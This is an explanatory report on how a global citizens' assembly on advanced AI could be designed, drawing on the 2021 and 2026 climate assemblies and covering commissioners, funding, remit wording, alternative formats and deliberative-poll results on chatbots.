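# Designing a global citizens' assembly on advanced AI

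## What a global citizens' assembly is and what has been tried

A global citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people from many countries, chosen by lottery, who study a question with the help of experts, discuss it over several weeks and write joint recommendations. There have been two, one on the climate and ecological crisis in 2021 and one on food and climate in early 2026. As of 5 December 2026, nobody has held one on artificial intelligence or announced a date. Several academics and campaign groups are calling for one, and the organisers of the 2026 assembly list AI governance among their future subjects.

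### Lotteries, assemblies and polls

The trial jury is the most familiar panel chosen by lottery. Court officials draw names from a public register, and a dozen or so people with no legal training listen to the evidence, argue in private and return a verdict. Choosing people for a public task by lottery is called sortition, though organisers also call it a civic or democratic lottery. A citizens' assembly applies this method to policy. Its members hear evidence and then deliberate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines deliberation as reasoned debate among citizens on matters of common concern. Unlike a jury, which decides its case, an assembly usually only makes recommendations.

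The *Impact Report 2025* from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, dates the first modern one to British Columbia in 2004 and counts more than 700 since. Ireland's are the best known because they helped break a political deadlock over same-sex marriage and abortion. France's climate assembly produced 149 proposals, several of which became law.

A plain lottery can produce an unrepresentative group when the group is this small. If organisers drew 100 names from a population that is half male and half female, about one draw in eighteen would give them at least 60 members of the same sex. To prevent this, organisers stratify the lottery, which means adjusting it so that the group matches set shares of age, gender, education, region or attitude. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* describes two steps, in which organisers first take a random sample and then select from it a group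 that matches the census or similar data. Some also match the group to public opinion on the subject so that, for example, people who care little about climate change get their share of the seats.

Citizens' assemblies are one kind of what researchers call a mini-public, a small group chosen to resemble a wider public and given information and time to deliberate. In a deliberative poll, another kind of mini-public, pollsters survey a random sample, brief the participants, let them talk in small groups and survey them again, usually alongside a control group that had no briefing. The poll measures how opinions changed. Participants don't draft a joint text, which is the main difference from an assembly. Meta has used this method with Stanford University to question people in many countries about its products, including its AI chatbots.

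### The two global assemblies

For a long time the global version existed only in political theory. John Dryzek of the University of Canberra, one of the few theorists who had proposed it, recalls that the idea went from conjecture to practice in about a decade. He writes this in the foreword to *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), the main evaluation of the first attempt. Dryzek asks readers to judge a global assembly against the other ways citizens can take part in world politics, which are poor. He considers the UN's public consultations for its 2015 development goals haphazard and mostly without consequence. Campaign groups do valuable work, but they are demographically unrepresentative, and organisations based in rich countries dominate them. This is a fair standard for a first attempt, but an assembly would have to meet a higher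 one if governments were to act on its advice.

Mellier and Wilson (2023), in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, describe how they and others started the 2021 assembly from within civil society and then sought links to COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. No government commissioned it, whereas national assemblies normally get their question from a president or a parliament, which then has to respond. An algorithm picked 100 points on the world map, weighted by population. Near each point, a local organisation, called the community host, looked for candidates in the street and door to door. The organisers then chose 100 members from this pool who together resembled the world's population in age, gender, education and views on climate change. Members met on video calls, with their hosts interpreting for them.

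The firmest finding from 2021 is probably that a global citizens' assembly can be held, though Mellier and Wilson report that much of the expert advice they received beforehand was that it could not be done. Members presented their People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth on 1 November 2021, the first day of the Glasgow summit. Mellier and Wilson date its completion to December, so the text presented there was presumably an earlier version.

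As well as convening the 100 members, the organisers offered a do-it-yourself kit to anyone who wanted to hold a local discussion on the same question. About 1,300 people from at least 41 countries took part in these community assemblies. Anyone could join, so the results can't be treated as a sample of world opinion. The format matters for AI because campaigners now want to start with it.

The second assembly came from the Global Citizens' Assembly, which despite its name is a standing programme and coalition. The Iswe Foundation, where both Mellier and Wilson work, convenes the programme. This time the programme was supporting a government, that of Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate summit and was trying to set up a "citizens' track" within the climate talks. The procedure, which the programme describes in *The Civic Assembly*, followed the 2021 pattern. In September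 2025 a location lottery chose the points on the map, with a slight tilt towards the regions most exposed to climate change. Each community host then found five to ten candidates, and in early January 2026 a second algorithm picked one person per point.

| | 2021 Global Assembly | 2026 Global Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How humanity can address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively | What to change in how people grow, share, eat and use food, so that all are nourished while the world tackles climate change |
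| Members | 100 | 105, from about 60 countries and territories |
| Time | 68 hours over 11 weeks, ending in December 2021 | 42 hours in 14 online sessions, 17 January to 14 March 2026 |
| Output | People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth | 22 Calls to Action |
| Political occasion | COP26 in Glasgow | Brazil's COP30 presidency |

Some of these figures vary slightly by source. The count of 11 weeks comes from *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, while Mellier and Wilson give twelve. For 2026, the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* gives 60 countries and territories, and the same organisation's *Global assemblies* gives "more than 60 countries". The session dates come from *Climate and food from a global perspective* by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for direct democracy. These discrepancies matter less than the drop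 from 68 hours to 42, which left members of the second assembly with over a third less time together than members of the first.

The declaration's 22 calls are quite specific. One is that at least three-quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practice instead of volume. Members also voted to protect forests and to phase down industrial animal farming. Mehr Demokratie writes that they "reached consensus", though the votes were not unanimous. Rich Wilson, in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), reports at least 85% support for every call.

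Nearly all of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the idea. Wilson helped start the first assembly and works for the foundation behind the second. The evaluation of the 2021 assembly is not fully independent either, since its lead author, Nicole Curato, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and another author had taken notes in its sessions. The evaluators disclose these roles and are frank about the faults they found. Still, the dates and head counts are easier to trust than the claims about what the assemblies achieved.

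### Why people want one for AI

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write, program and reason across many subjects, and their expected successors, including systems that would exceed human ability. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. What these companies release, and how fast, affects people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in either country and no shares in the companies. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that a handful of companies and a couple of governments are "deciding on behalf of everyone else".

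Landemore directs part of her criticism at the experts who warn about AI. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for the benefit of society. Landemore observes that their statement treats society as a beneficiary but gives it no part in the steering. Much the same is true of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It calls for an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing that progress, but addresses this request only to the US government.

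A second argument is more about getting rivals to cooperate than about fairness. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) note that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies, both said that the pace of development should ease, yet the race went on. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, explain this as a "stag hunt", a situation from game theory. Hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, each player in a stag hunt prefers to cooperate, provided that the others will.

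If that model is right, the companies and governments need assurance more than force. Landemore and Tang divide assurance into two parts: verification that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness all sides find credible. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could do the verification, but a rival government would have no reason to trust them as witnesses while the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds. The proposed assembly is meant to be that witness, representing humanity's diversity and independent of both companies and states. This would work only if Washington and Beijing really prefer a shared slowdown to winning, which is disputed, and find 100 or so strangers more believable than each other's inspectors, which is untested.

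### Who has called for it

The calls go back at least to June 2023, when Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) applied the idea of choosing citizens by lottery to AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, published in Fortune magazine. Landemore later said the three wanted in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. In September 2024 the British non-profit Connected by Data published a set of options. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* summarises its five templates, which include a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports. Patel and Wilson argued for a global assembly on AI in March 2025.

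Others want something looser. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the French organisation Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance. The coalition aims for a continuous global consultation, according to Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*. Missions Publiques had already run a project on the future of the internet that involved more than 5,500 people in 77 countries, as Democracy Without Borders reports.

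Landemore's own plan of August 2026 puts the assembly last, for want of time. It has three tiers:

- AI companies would use their chatbots, which already reach around a billion people each, to ask the public what AI should and should never do. A draft statement could be ready within months.
- People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies would follow, and a concluding global assembly, with the UN as its natural convener, could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

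Landemore concedes that the first tier is weak on its own. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the values built into the models affect how they summarise users' answers. The Economist compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The human tiers are meant to correct this. But the plan could easily stop halfway, because its quickest part depends on the companies and its most representative part comes last.

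### Where things stand in December 2026

The most active campaign is the Citizens' Track on AI Governance, which takes its name and much of its thinking from the climate work. Davies, Field Reid, Oman and colleagues (2026) published its founding paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, in July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. They ask the leaders of international AI bodies to create points where the results of public deliberation can enter their work, and they ask funders to pay for local assemblies and for deliberation across borders. The Iswe Foundation is among the campaign's backers. In *Where everyone on Earth can take part*, the Global Citizens' Assembly lists AI governance, climate change and global health as issues its long-term model is intended to address, but it gives no date or budget for the work on AI.

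The campaign has an obvious funding gap. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026) lists the university and the Swiss foreign ministry among the seed funders of the first phase. By the end of July, the next phase had no dedicated budget, according to Connected by Data's *Tim weeknotes* (2026), where Tim Davies set a goal of hundreds of community assemblies before the next UN Global Dialogue. In line with that goal, the September events on the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, were workshops to design a toolkit for local groups. Campaigners are also interested in the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The 2026 food assembly took about six months from the location lottery to the last session, so a full assembly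 in time for that summit would have to start almost immediately.

There have been many participatory processes on AI below the global level. The University of Sheffield describes a case book of more than 80 from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports on a citizens' assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Some events called assemblies are much shorter. The online transnational assembly on AI that European Alternatives (2026) held in May lasted four hours, less than a tenth of the time that members of the 2026 Global Assembly spent together.

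Anyone who wants to hold a global assembly on advanced AI therefore has two full-scale precedents, both on climate, and has to settle these matters roughly in this order:

1. Who commissions the assembly, and what question it gets.
2. Whether one central assembly is the right format, or many local dialogues, or a deliberative poll.
3. How to divide 100 or so seats among nearly 200 countries.
4. How to find and select the members.
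5. How to brief them on a technology that changes from month to month and on which experts disagree.
6. How to handle translation, time zones and poor internet access.
7. How to run the discussion, and how much agreement a recommendation needs.
8. How to connect the results to the institutions and companies that decide.
9. What authority, if any, the recommendations can claim.

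## Who commissions the assembly and what it is asked

The commissioner of an assembly is the body that calls for it and receives its report. The 2021 Global Assembly had no commissioner. According to its organisers' summary, Global Assembly (2022), no international institution was asking for such a body when they began. Curato and colleagues found that this let the organisers concentrate on logistics but left them without an agreed channel to decision-makers. Some organisers preferred to have no commissioner because they valued their independence and expected institutions to ignore the recommendations anyway. One told the evaluators that the more freely citizens set their own agenda, the further they may end up from any specific policy debate. Choosing a commissioner for an assembly on AI largely means deciding how much independence to give up, and to whom.

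### Possible commissioners

The UN and the governments that host AI summits are the obvious candidates to commission the assembly. Citizens' Track on AI names the UN Global Dialogue and the 2027 Geneva summit as key moments. A host wants its summit to succeed and can offer the assembly a place on the programme and a hearing from delegates, but the summit's schedule may not fit the assembly's. The Global Citizens' Assembly supported Brazil's COP30 presidency, but its members first met in January 2026, after the summit had closed in November 2025.

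Hosts can also influence the members. In 2021 Alok Sharma, the president of COP26, was one of two invited speakers in the second block of sessions, according to Participedia's *Global Assembly on the Climate & Ecological Crisis* (2022), an entry in an online catalogue of participatory projects. This was not improper, but members were hearing from the politician whose summit they were about to advise. The UN has a different weakness as a host, because its bodies tend to work by consensus. Both the United States and China would have to accept a question about limits on AI, which might make it very bland.

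A group of states could commission the assembly faster. Countries that use advanced AI but don't build it want a say over it, and they have regulators at home and diplomats who can present the results abroad. No group of states has ever commissioned a global assembly. The main risk is that the assembly would look like a lobby against the governments that stayed out, which would defeat Landemore and Tang's idea of it as a witness that both Washington and Beijing believe.

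Foundations have provided most of the funding so far. Participedia lists five funders for 2021: the UK branch of the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation, the Climate Emergency Collaboration Group, the European Climate Foundation, One Project and the Scottish Government. Global Citizens' Assembly's *A global network driving citizen-led governance* lists the Climate Emergency Collaboration Group and the European Climate Foundation as funders again in 2026, alongside the Wellcome Trust and three others. Foundations can pay quickly and rarely want to control the text, but they can't put recommendations into effect.

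Funders who exist to speed up climate action paid for an assembly on climate, and Curato and colleagues found that its members hardly ever questioned whether climate change is real. The evaluators look for the reasons in the recruitment and the expert input, and they report no interference by funders. Still, a sceptic would notice that the head of the European Climate Foundation, an architect of the Paris Agreement, spoke at the launch of the assembly's declaration, whose first point endorses that agreement. If foundations that campaign for slower AI development paid for an assembly that then recommended it, critics would quickly make the same connection. A mixed group of funders, including some who want faster AI development, would help more than any statement of neutrality.

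### Money and cooperation from AI companies

AI companies have plenty of money to fund an assembly, and they now have a reason to, because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk for them. It has also become a political liability for governments. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes how companies treated early experiments with public input as "nice to have" and kept them away from real decisions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paid for ten of these experiments in 2023. In one of them, *Recursive Public*, by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, about a thousand people worked out their priorities for AI governance.

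Advocates of public deliberation disagree about how closely to involve AI companies. Landemore's plan has companies act first because their chatbots already reach so many people. The Citizens' Track makes no separate request of them. There is a decent case for involving companies, since they decide what to train and release, and they know things about their unreleased systems that nobody else does. A recommendation they have promised to answer is also worth more than one they first read about in the press. But the assembly would be judging the conduct of its funders. A company could steer it without changing the report by funding a question about how chatbots should behave instead of one about whether to build the next system.

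Organisers could resolve much of this dispute by treating money and cooperation separately. The 2026 food assembly came close to doing so. Its list of funders includes no food company, but the group that advised on its evidence included an employee of Bayer, which sells seeds and pesticides, and the coordinator of the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa. AI companies could likewise give evidence, correct factual errors in the briefing and promise in advance to reply in public, without having any say over the question or the text.

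Foundations have paid for two global assemblies, so there is little reason to take industry money for a third of the same size. A programme with hundreds of local assemblies would cost far more, which would make industry money tempting again. In that case, the least bad arrangement is probably a fund run by independent trustees, with several rival companies paying in advance so that none can withdraw its share after a result it dislikes. Some people would still distrust this arrangement, and the Chinese government might well do so if all the companies were American.

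### Who runs it

Someone other than the commissioner usually organises the assembly, and in 2021 the organising was the weaker part of the design. A ten-person group called the Central Circle set the strategy and took the main decisions. Six of its members were based in Europe, three in Africa and one in Asia, whereas 85% of assembly members came from the "majority world", the evaluators' term for the Global South. The organisers described their structure as non-hierarchical, but the nine regional organisations that recruited and supported the community hosts, called cluster facilitators, did not see it that way. One of them told Curato and colleagues that the facilitators were the assembly's public face but had no part in its decisions.

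The assembly had no independent board, and no body was responsible for handling complaints. As a result, several community hosts couldn't tell who was in charge. One host, in Western Asia, felt that a late payment to a member had damaged the host's reputation. The evaluators also documented isolated cases in which hosts failed to pass on reimbursements or members never got their stipend. These members could turn only to their host, who might have been responsible for the problem. The organisers attributed some of the payment delays to regions being cut off from global financial markets.

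The Iswe Foundation convened the 2026 assembly with three advisory groups, on strategy, methodology and evidence. The methodology group includes a member of the 2021 assembly, a former cluster facilitator and one of the 2021 evaluators. This is an improvement, but the Global Citizens' Assembly lists no complaints body, and the advisory groups can't overrule the foundation.

Suspicion of capture will be strong in an assembly on AI, so it needs a board that can approve the question, the budget and the choice of experts. The board should publish its reasons. Its composition should be close to that of the assembly, as Curato and colleagues suggest for the Central Circle, and funders should have no seats. Assembly members should be able to reach a complaints officer in their own language, without going through their host. The evaluators add that somebody has to pay for the time spent on grant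 applications. Otherwise only organisations in rich countries can afford to be there when the main choices are made.

### What it costs

Participedia puts the funding for the 2021 assembly at nearly $1 million. The organisers don't seem to have published a breakdown, so the table estimates the main items. Each of the 100 members received a $600 stipend, which comes to $60,000, or about 6% of the total. The head counts and hours are from the 2021 assembly, where 64% of members needed a translator and the discussions ran in 20 small groups. All the rates except the stipend are assumptions.

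| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Members' stipends | 100 × $600 | $60,000 |
| Interpreters | 64 members × 68 hours × $25 | $108,800 |
| Facilitators and notetakers | 20 groups × 2 people × 136 hours (half for preparation) × $25 | $136,000 |
| Community hosts | 100 × $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Cluster facilitators | 9 × $15,000 | $135,000 |
| Core team, briefing materials, technology, publicity, evaluation | Remainder | $360,200 |
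| **Total** | | **$1,000,000** |

On these figures, the stipend is a poor place to save money. It came to less than $9 an hour, and some members in war zones or places with bad connections had to spend it on a safe venue or a device. Doubling it would add only $60,000, while professional interpreters at $75 an hour would add almost $218,000. Each extra member costs about $5,000, including a host, an interpreter and a share of the facilitation, so an assembly of 200 would cost roughly $500,000 more than one of 100. In background notes from Science in Public, an Australian science communication firm, the planners of an earlier project also weighed size against money. They thought 100 members would be good, 150 better and 200 "better still", but the number would depend on funding.

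The true cost in 2021 was higher than $1 million because volunteers did part of the work. Volunteer scientists translated technical material that the hosts' volunteer translators couldn't manage, and members of the Central Circle started work before they had secured any funding. A budget for an assembly on AI should treat $1 million as a minimum and allow both time and money for legal work. Cluster facilitators in authoritarian countries told the evaluators that official approval for this kind of online activity takes at least a year.

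### The genome editing assembly

The closest precedent for a global assembly on a technology is a proposed assembly on genome editing (making targeted changes to DNA), which seems never to have met. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed it in the journal *Science*. Members would hear experts and advocates for a week or more, deliberate and write a report. The organisers had conceived the idea with a documentary company the year before and were still looking for partners and money when the article appeared, CRISPR Medicine News reported in *Genome editing must be democratised say leading scientists and practitioners*. *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing*, from the US science policy institute CSPO, describes a plan for 100 participants to meet for five days after a round of national deliberations.

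Some of the national work went ahead, with citizens' juries in Australia and the UK. But *Benefits and limitations of public participation in decisions about science* (2024) finds that the public has had very little input into the technical side of the debate on heritable genome editing. One session at an international summit in 2023 presented the public engagement projects, but it didn't feed into the technical discussion.

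It is unclear why the global assembly stalled. The pandemic arrived while the organisers were raising money, which probably made that harder. They had a prestigious article, a film and a list of intended recipients. According to Participedia, the list ranged from the UN Secretary-General to government ministers, but none of them had asked for the report. The 2021 climate assembly had no commissioner either, but it had a summit with a fixed date, and it met online.

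The questions also differed greatly between the two levels of the genome project. For the global assembly, Dryzek and colleagues suggested asking, "Should there be global principles for the regulation of genome editing technologies?" After a week of studying the subject, 100 people would probably answer yes, which would tell a regulator almost nothing. The British jury of September 2022, made up of 21 patients and family members affected by genetic conditions, considered whether there are any circumstances in which a UK government should consider changing the law to allow the intentional editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. That question specifies who would act, what they would do and for what purpose, and either answer is possible. Even so, four days were barely enough, and Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023)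 identifies time as the main source of pressure.

### How to write a remit

The remit is the question an assembly is asked and the limits of what it may recommend. Connected by Data's 2024 options paper distinguishes three levels at which people can deliberate about AI: values, governance and applications. A values question might be what AI should never do, a governance question who decides whether a more capable system may go on sale, and an application question whether schools should use AI to mark exams. Application questions mostly belong to national assemblies, because schools, courts and hospitals differ so much between countries. Values questions suit a global assembly better but tend to produce answers that nobody could oppose. Governance questions are probably the best fit, since no single country can settle how the world controls a technology that crosses borders, and members can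 bring their values to them.

The question put to the 2021 assembly was too wide, and this weakened its recommendations. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, an expert committee chose the question, which asked only how to address the climate crisis in a "fair and effective" way. The resulting declaration has seven main points, including that equity must be a core focus in meeting the goals of the Paris Agreement and that schools should teach about climate change. Few negotiators at Glasgow would have objected to either of these points or changed anything because of them. The boldest point is that nature should be legally protected from "ecocide". Curato and colleagues observed that members justified it by high-level principles such as fairness and didn't look closely at how it would work.

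A broad question doesn't guarantee a broad discussion, because somebody still has to decide what goes into the briefing. At the 2021 climate assembly, the materials and discussions concentrated on cutting emissions and neglected adaptation, although adaptation matters most to the poorer countries from which most members came. The broad wording meant that the agenda was set in the information booklet, where fewer people would notice the choice than if it had been made in the question.

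The 2026 question was narrower, covering only food. According to Mehr Demokratie, members were asked what changes, "if any", people should make. They produced more specific proposals, such as the one on farm subsidies, in much less time. The narrower question is the most likely reason, although the drafting methods may also have differed.

### Three possible questions on advanced AI

For a remit to be usable, members must be able to answer it, someone must be able to act on their answer, and the question must still matter in a year. The three drafts below can be checked against these criteria.

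- **Broad:** How can humanity develop advanced AI in a fair and safe way?
- **Tied to a live decision:** Should there be limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and if so, who should decide when to raise them?
- **Technical:** How low may a model's perplexity fall before its developer has to prove that its safeguards work?

The broad question is the 2021 question with the subject changed. Anybody can answer it, and it will matter for decades. But it isn't addressed to anyone in particular, so a company could welcome the answer and then start training a larger model without contradicting it.

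The second draft comes from a proposal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. They want the leading AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, surpasses people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

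Assembly members could answer this question because it depends on how much risk is acceptable and whom to trust with the decision, and engineers have no special authority on either. The companies could act on the answer, and so could any government that wanted to turn a voluntary limit into law.

The third test is harder to meet because the companies may have adopted or forgotten the proposal by the time an AI assembly reports. The 2026 food assembly took about six months, not counting fundraising and legal approvals. The draft therefore doesn't mention OpenAI or any particular measure. Whoever designs the limits, someone needs the power to change them.

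OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in its statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. A question about when to raise the limits takes this for granted. Some members may conclude that AI should stop well short of human ability, and others that limits would only delay new medicines. A better question borrows "if any" from the food assembly: "What limits, if any, should there be on how capable AI becomes, and who should decide when to change them?" The word "change" allows for tightening limits as well as loosening them. The remit should also state who has promised to reply, and by what date.

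The technical draft comes from the same debate. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, a week before the statement, Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for limits across the industry. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next word, so a model that gave the correct word a probability of one in ten every time would have a perplexity of 10. Companies could act on a perplexity limit at once, but assembly members have no way to judge whether it should be 5 or 4.9. They would adopt whichever number the most persuasive expert gave them, and their answer would be useless as soon as the industry chose another measure. Members can judge how sure the public should be of the safeguards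 before a company goes further, and specialists can then turn that judgement into a threshold.

### Letting members and the public set part of the agenda

Even a well-written remit reflects the interests of whoever wrote it. Curato and colleagues call for a way to choose the agenda democratically, though they admit that more work is needed on how to do this worldwide. Some partial models exist.

One way to choose the question is to ask the public first. *Recursive Public* used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on one another's short statements and software maps where they agree and disagree. A commissioner could run a similar exercise for a month or two and pick the question from the subjects that rank highest. This is cheap, but it favours people who are already online and interested. The community assemblies that campaigners are planning could correct for that if organisers asked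 each group which decision about AI it most wants a say in. The genome project's national deliberations, which were to come before the global one, could have served a similar purpose.

The other option is to let members choose some of the topics during the assembly. In 2021 members proposed topics while they watched COP26 online, and in December they worked on the three that emerged: education, energy, and the monitoring and enforcement of promises. By then the summit, their main audience, had ended. An AI assembly could do this much earlier. If it had 68 hours, it might set aside 14 of them, about a fifth, and have members choose the topics by the end of the second week, which would leave time to find experts. The commissioner would have to promise to answer these recommendations on the same terms as the rest, or members would soon realize that their own topics counted for less.

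## One assembly, many local dialogues or a deliberative poll

The 2021 and 2026 Global Assemblies both used the most demanding format, in which about 100 people from around the world meet for weeks and write a text together. Organisers could instead hold the same discussion in dozens of countries at once, survey thousands of people before and after a weekend of briefing, or collect opinions online. An assembly produces written recommendations, local dialogues produce a set of votes for each country, and a deliberative poll produces percentages for and against proposals that somebody else wrote. Most online platforms produce a ranked list of statements or a set of survey answers.

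### What each format produces

Assembly members can weigh proposals against one another and reject some. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly on how the government of Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, should use AI. Forty residents chosen by lottery met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. A global assembly works the same way, but its members come from different countries and have to persuade each other before anything reaches the final text. This is why Landemore wants a single assembly to set the pace of AI development. If Americans and Chinese deliberated separately, each group could recommend that the other country slow down first.

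World Wide Views is the best-known example of parallel local dialogues. On 6 June 2015, six months before the Paris climate summit, the Danish Board of Technology coordinated a day of discussions on climate and energy among almost 10,000 people in 76 countries. Most sites had about 100 participants, who worked from the same briefing materials and voted on the same questions, so the results were comparable across countries. Missions Publiques used a similar design in 2020 for We, the Internet, its project on the future of the internet.

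In this format everyone can speak their own language, and a diplomat from Kenya can look up what Kenyans thought. But participants never hear from anyone abroad, and they can't change the questions, because the results would no longer be comparable between countries. A worldwide average is also hard to interpret. If organisers recruit 100 people in India and 100 in Denmark and pool the votes, each Indian participant represents about 14 million people and each Dane about 60,000. Unless the organisers weight the total by population, each country's own results are more useful.

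Online platforms are the quickest format. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, runs Global Dialogues, repeated rounds of online questions to people in many countries. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announces a round on what people want from AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. In 2023 the organisation and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. A platform can repeat its questions every few months, which suits a technology that changes as fast as AI. However, most people on these platforms answer or vote alone, without defending their view to someone who disagrees.

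AI agents could also do the deliberating. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested agents that each represent one person in a policy discussion. The agents reliably moved policies towards what their person wanted, but those instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence. In an experiment with 746 people, participants preferred these agents to giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single model and direct participation. That is a good result for subjects on which nobody would otherwise consult the public, but a weak reason to replace 100 assembly members, since an assembly on AI is partly meant to show that people are still in charge.

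Connected by Data's options paper of 2024 covers most of this ground in five templates:

- **Review of summits and reports:** citizens deliberate on what AI summits and scientific reports have produced.
- **Independent assembly:** a global assembly devoted to AI.
- **Distributed dialogues:** a series of discussions across the world.
- **Collective intelligence:** a process that uses technology to gather and combine people's views.
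- **Commissioned topics:** deliberative processes that already exist take on questions about AI.

The review and commissioned-topic templates are the cheapest ways to start. A review gives citizens a finished document to react to, so nobody has to invent a question, but whoever wrote it has largely set the agenda. A commissioned topic uses recruitment and local partners that another programme has already paid for. The Global Citizens' Assembly could do this by devoting one of its future assemblies to AI, though that would mean waiting for a slot. None of the templates covers deliberative polls, although these polls have produced most of the published data on what people from several countries think about AI after discussing it.

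### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Ordinary polls often ask people about subjects they have hardly considered. A deliberative poll tries to estimate what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider them properly. The 2023 poll on AI chatbots, which Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report in detail, followed these steps:

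1. **Sample.** Ideally, pollsters draw people at random from the whole population. Here the polling firm YouGov used its online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys.
2. **First survey.** YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to join an online discussion. About a third were interested.
3. **Control group.** The organisers invited 3,974 of the interested people to the event and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which answered the surveys but got no briefing or discussion.
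4. **Briefing.** Participants received background material and arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. An advisory committee had vetted the material.
5. **Small groups.** Participants discussed the proposals by video over a weekend. Software managed the speaking queue and nudged people who had said nothing.
6. **Questions to experts.** Each group agreed on questions, which a panel of experts with competing views answered in a plenary session.
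7. **Second survey.** Both groups answered the policy questions again. In the end there were 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control group.

The analysts then subtract the control group's change from the participants' change, because people may also change their minds for other reasons, such as the news. For example, both groups rated their support, from 0 to 10, for the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations to improve the service even if the user doesn't know. Support fell by 0.97 points among American participants, from 5.11 to 4.15, and by 0.37 points in the American control group. The effect of the event was therefore about 0.6 points, and more than a third of the participants' change would probably have happened anyway.

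### What the polls on Meta's products found

The largest deliberative poll so far took place in December 2022, when Meta wanted advice on bullying in virtual reality, particularly in members-only spaces. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, who spoke 23 languages, and a control group of similar size. Meta gives the number of participants as 6,488. The sample was meant to represent the world's social media users, with the main exception of China. After considering 56 proposals, participants were more willing to let companies monitor private spaces, but they did not support the harshest penalties, and only 43% wanted to remove spaces with repeated bullying.

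The table gives the largest shifts the Stanford lab highlights from the bullying poll, then the three largest changes in support or opposition from the chatbot poll. These are changes among participants, before subtracting the control group's.

| Position | Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video from members-only virtual spaces | 32 countries | 59% | 71% |
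| Creators of spaces with repeated bullying should have to take a course in moderation | 32 countries | 67% | 78% |
| Chatbots should not use past conversations without telling the user | United States | 36% | 52% |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | Spain | 38% | 54% |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role | United States | 43% | 58% |

Some of these shifts come from people making up their minds for the first time. On the proposal about entertaining chatbots, the share of Americans who answered "don't know" fell by almost 11 points, which accounts for most of the 16-point rise in support. A deliberative poll is valuable partly because many people have no view on a new technology until they have heard the arguments. Participants also learned some facts. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot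 to "hallucinate" rose by 16 to 21 points.

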